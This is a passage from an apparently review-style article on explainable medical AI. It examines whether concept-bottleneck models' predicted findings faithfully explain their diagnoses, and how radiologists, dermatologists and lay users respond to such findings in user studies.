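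Many of the edits also came close to stating the new answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words, such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" practically gives the answer "no". When the edited reasoning was presented as the model's own preceding text, edits to whether a finding was present changed the answer to match 86% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74% for MedGemma. In the same setup, edits that swapped left and right changed the answer to match 17% and 47% of the time, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions. A doctor who used the written reasoning to check which side the model based its answer on could therefore easily be misled.

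## Studies of clinicians who see predicted findings

The tests so far examine the model, but a clinic also needs to know how seeing the predicted findings affects doctors. Doctors may like the explanation, diagnose more accurately with it, or notice more often when the model is wrong, and researchers can find any one of these effects without the others. To isolate the effect of the findings, researchers have to compare doctors who see the model's diagnosis and findings with doctors who see only the diagnosis. If they used unaided doctors as the comparison, they couldn't separate the benefit of the findings from the benefit of the diagnosis.

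None of these outcomes measures faithfulness. If two models display the same diagnoses and findings for every patient, but only one computes the diagnosis from the findings, doctors will react to both in the same way.

### One radiologist's scores for chest X-ray explanations

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, measured only how clinically relevant an explanation looks to an expert. Their model, XpertXAI, is a strict bottleneck with 17 concepts that a radiologist helped choose, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". Its explanation shows the two highest-scoring concepts.

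A radiologist with over ten years of experience reviewed 60 chest X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, and scored each explanation from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heatmaps from three common methods mostly scored 0, because they often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes reports, did fairly well on healthy X-rays but often missed the signs of cancer. A bottleneck model that learned its concepts without an expert's list often scored 2 or 3 on X-rays with cancer, but reported spurious findings on healthy ones. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of those with cancer. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

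This is evidence that XpertXAI's explanations are clinically grounded, but it comes from one radiologist. The paper mentions "our expert radiologist" in describing both how the concepts were grouped and how the explanations were judged, so the same person probably helped design the winning method and judged its explanations. The heatmaps explained a different network. For a healthy X-ray, the concept list contains only "unremarkable", which nearly repeats the diagnosis. The radiologist did not use the explanations to make diagnoses, so the study cannot show whether they improve decisions or expose errors.

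### Proto-Caps and six radiologists

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, by Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, reports a small study of all three outcomes. The study tested Proto-Caps, the capsule network that computes malignancy from stored examples of each concept. Proto-Caps can show a user a score for each concept and a picture of a typical nodule with that score.

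Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm, where the researchers also work, took part. Four were senior radiologists with over nine years of experience, and two were assistant physicians with three years or less. Five assessed lung nodules daily and one weekly. They first answered questions about AI. When asked what makes a model trustworthy, five mentioned performance in testing and four mentioned explanations.

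They then assessed 36 nodules with the model's output beside each. There were three versions of the output, with 12 nodules each:

- A: the malignancy score alone
- B: the malignancy score and the concept scores
- C: the malignancy score, the concept scores and the example pictures

In each version, the model was right about six nodules and wrong about six, with equal numbers of benign and malignant predictions. The radiologists, who had no time limit, rated each nodule's malignancy, their own certainty, and their confidence in the model's output.

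Most of them liked the explanations. Five of the six answered "rather yes" when asked whether the concept scores helped them determine malignancy, and three gave that answer about the pictures. Three thought the scores made their work easier, and four thought the pictures did. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria to check. Four wanted the model to consider more information, such as the nodule's size and the patient's smoking history.

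When the model was right, the clinicians' accuracy rose with each addition to the explanation and was highest with concept scores and pictures. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was about the same with concept scores as with no explanation, but lower with scores and pictures. Their confidence in wrong outputs also tended to rise as the explanation grew, while their confidence in right outputs hardly changed. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it should be rejected. The researchers compare it to a finding from psychology that explaining a hypothesis makes people more confident in it.

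Six readers are too few to show how common over-reliance is, or even that the pictures caused it. Each version produced only 36 answers to wrong outputs, six from each radiologist. If the radiologists' true accuracy were 60% with two of the versions, chance would produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points between them over a third of the time, even if all the answers were independent. They were not, because the radiologists all judged the same six nodules in each version. The nodules also differed between versions, so those in version C may have been harder. Five favourable answers out of six are compatible with a true share of satisfied radiologists anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

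The study conditions were also artificial. The radiologists saw a single two-dimensional slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. Half the outputs they saw were wrong, compared with about 7% in the model's original tests. The nodules came from LIDC-IDRI, so an output counted as wrong if it disagreed with earlier radiologists' suspicion of cancer. The researchers call the study a primary investigation and say larger groups are needed.

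### Larger studies in dermatology

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. The model predicts visual characteristics of a mole, such as "grey patterns", and outputs "melanoma" if it detects at least two characteristics of melanoma. Anyone can therefore check that the diagnosis follows from the predicted characteristics.

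Each clinician diagnosed images of 14 moles, half of them melanomas, and one repeated image. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart. The first time they worked alone, the second time they saw the model's diagnosis, and the third time they also saw the characteristics the model had detected and outlines showing where. Chanda and colleagues report average confidence and trust scores separately for images on which the model was certain and those on which it was uncertain. The table combines these averages.

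| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis clearly helped, but adding the findings made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.34). Adding them raised the accuracy of 52 clinicians and lowered that of 34.

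Chanda and colleagues report that the predicted findings increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. These percentages exaggerate the effects, since both scores rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The paper probably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which inflates the result because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

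Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the study neither confirms nor rules out over-reliance. Because the model was 81% accurate, each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses. There is no sign that the findings helped clinicians notice errors. Showing clinicians how certain the model was did not help them adjust their trust either. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the model was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

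*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find an improvement in accuracy. In this second study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 moles with the model's diagnosis alone, then again at least two weeks later with its predicted findings as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), equivalent to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

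In this second study, the researchers gave the model parallel heads so that they could also train it on images without annotated characteristics. The displayed findings therefore no longer determined the diagnosis, so the study that found a significant benefit was the one with the less faithful explanation. Other differences could also explain the benefit, because the second model was more accurate, the dermatologists had fewer tasks, and they saw only the finding about which the model was most confident. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that unfaithful explanations work better, but it shows that findings can accompany better decisions without being the reason for the model's diagnosis. They may direct a doctor's attention to something useful in the image.

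In both studies, clinicians always saw the findings last, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice could explain some of the changes. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly. Showing the findings first to half of the participants would have shown whether practice had an effect.

The second study also counted the dermatologists' eye fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. With the findings displayed, dermatologists made an average of 22.7 fixations when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. With the diagnosis alone, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. They evidently looked harder when they disagreed, with or without the findings. For wrong diagnoses, adding the findings did not significantly change their eye movements.

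### Letting users change the findings

In the largest study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited 705 members of the public, rather than clinicians, to classify either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or photographs as one of two sparrow species. They assigned each person to one kind of support, so practice cannot explain differences between the groups. Everyone with support saw a strict bottleneck's output for ten items, which was right for eight and wrong for two.

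| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and findings | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and findings that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding the findings to the answer did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw the findings were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). The bird task showed no significant difference of this kind. The email result is the opposite of the pattern among the six radiologists in Ulm.

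About a third of the people who could change the findings never did. With these people excluded, the group's accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. Excluding them biases the comparison in favour of the findings, because people who change findings may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, since excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email task.

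Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a similar tool to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin lesions using a bottleneck that displayed 22 concepts, any of which they could change with a slider. The clinicians were right 78% of the time and the model 70%. The study had no comparison group that worked without the predicted findings, so it cannot show whether the findings helped.

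The clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of the images where they changed nothing. When they changed a finding, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time, which is closer to the model's actual accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians who did not test the model trusted it too much. But clinicians may have changed findings mainly because they already doubted the diagnosis.

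The clinicians' changes generally improved the accuracy of the findings or left it unchanged, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis. Simulated corrections have produced better results. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* simulated a clinician who knew which findings were wrong and replaced each with its annotated value, which raised the AUC by 0.139 for nodules in LIDC-IDRI, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. The real clinicians changed two or three findings per image when they changed any, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

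### Accepting a diagnosis when its findings look right

A doctor might accept the model's diagnosis only if the displayed findings look right. This rule catches errors if wrong findings and wrong diagnoses tend to occur in the same patients. Otherwise, it gives false assurance. The table shows two hypothetical models that each diagnose 80 of 100 nodules correctly. Model A computes the diagnosis from its findings, and most of its wrong diagnoses result from wrong findings. Model B predicts the findings and the diagnosis with parallel heads, and its errors in one are unrelated to its errors in the other.

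| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings right, diagnosis right | 72 | 72 |
| Findings right, diagnosis wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Findings wrong, diagnosis right | 8 | 8 |
| Findings wrong, diagnosis wrong | 16 | 2 |
| Diagnoses the doctor accepts | 76 | 90 |
| Accepted diagnoses that are right | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong diagnoses caught | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With Model A, the rule catches most of the errors. With Model B, an accepted diagnosis is no more likely to be right than any other, but the doctor will probably feel more certain of it after checking the findings. Model B's findings are right for 90 nodules and Model A's for only 76, so a developer who compared the two by concept agreement would choose Model B, even though the rule is useless for it.

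The rule can catch some errors even if the model ignores its findings, because both heads may fail on the same difficult nodules, as probably happened with DS-HCBN. But this only helps a doctor catch errors on difficult images. If the model is misled by something unrelated to the findings, such as a mark in the corner of the scan, the findings may show no errors. The rule can also fail when a faithful model weighs correct findings badly, so a doctor should check both that the findings are true and that they support the diagnosis. Developers can count the cases in the first four rows for any model, using held-out patients with annotated findings and confirmed diagnoses.

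A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a wrong finding would also reject some correct ones. *ReCAP* (2026), which describes a method for choosing concepts one at a time, reports that, averaged over five datasets, 27% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method were based on at least one wrong concept. The figure for the new method was 9.6%.

People may already behave this way to some extent. Bogani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the bird-task items that the model had classified correctly. Among people who could see the findings but not change them, each wrong finding lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 28%. Wrong findings did not have this effect on people who could change them. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the effect within the first group was not significant on its own.

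The figures in the table also hold only if the doctor always recognises a wrong finding. If a doctor objects to 60% of the wrong sets of findings and 10% of the right ones, the rule catches only 10 of Model A's 20 errors and rejects 12 of its 80 correct diagnoses. Real performance could be worse where experts disagree about the findings, because one dermatologist may reject a list that another would accept. When Chanda and colleagues had clinicians choose the characteristics that explained their own diagnoses, the average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same mole was 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no characteristics in common) to 1 (identical lists). The overlap between the study's model and a clinician was 0.27.
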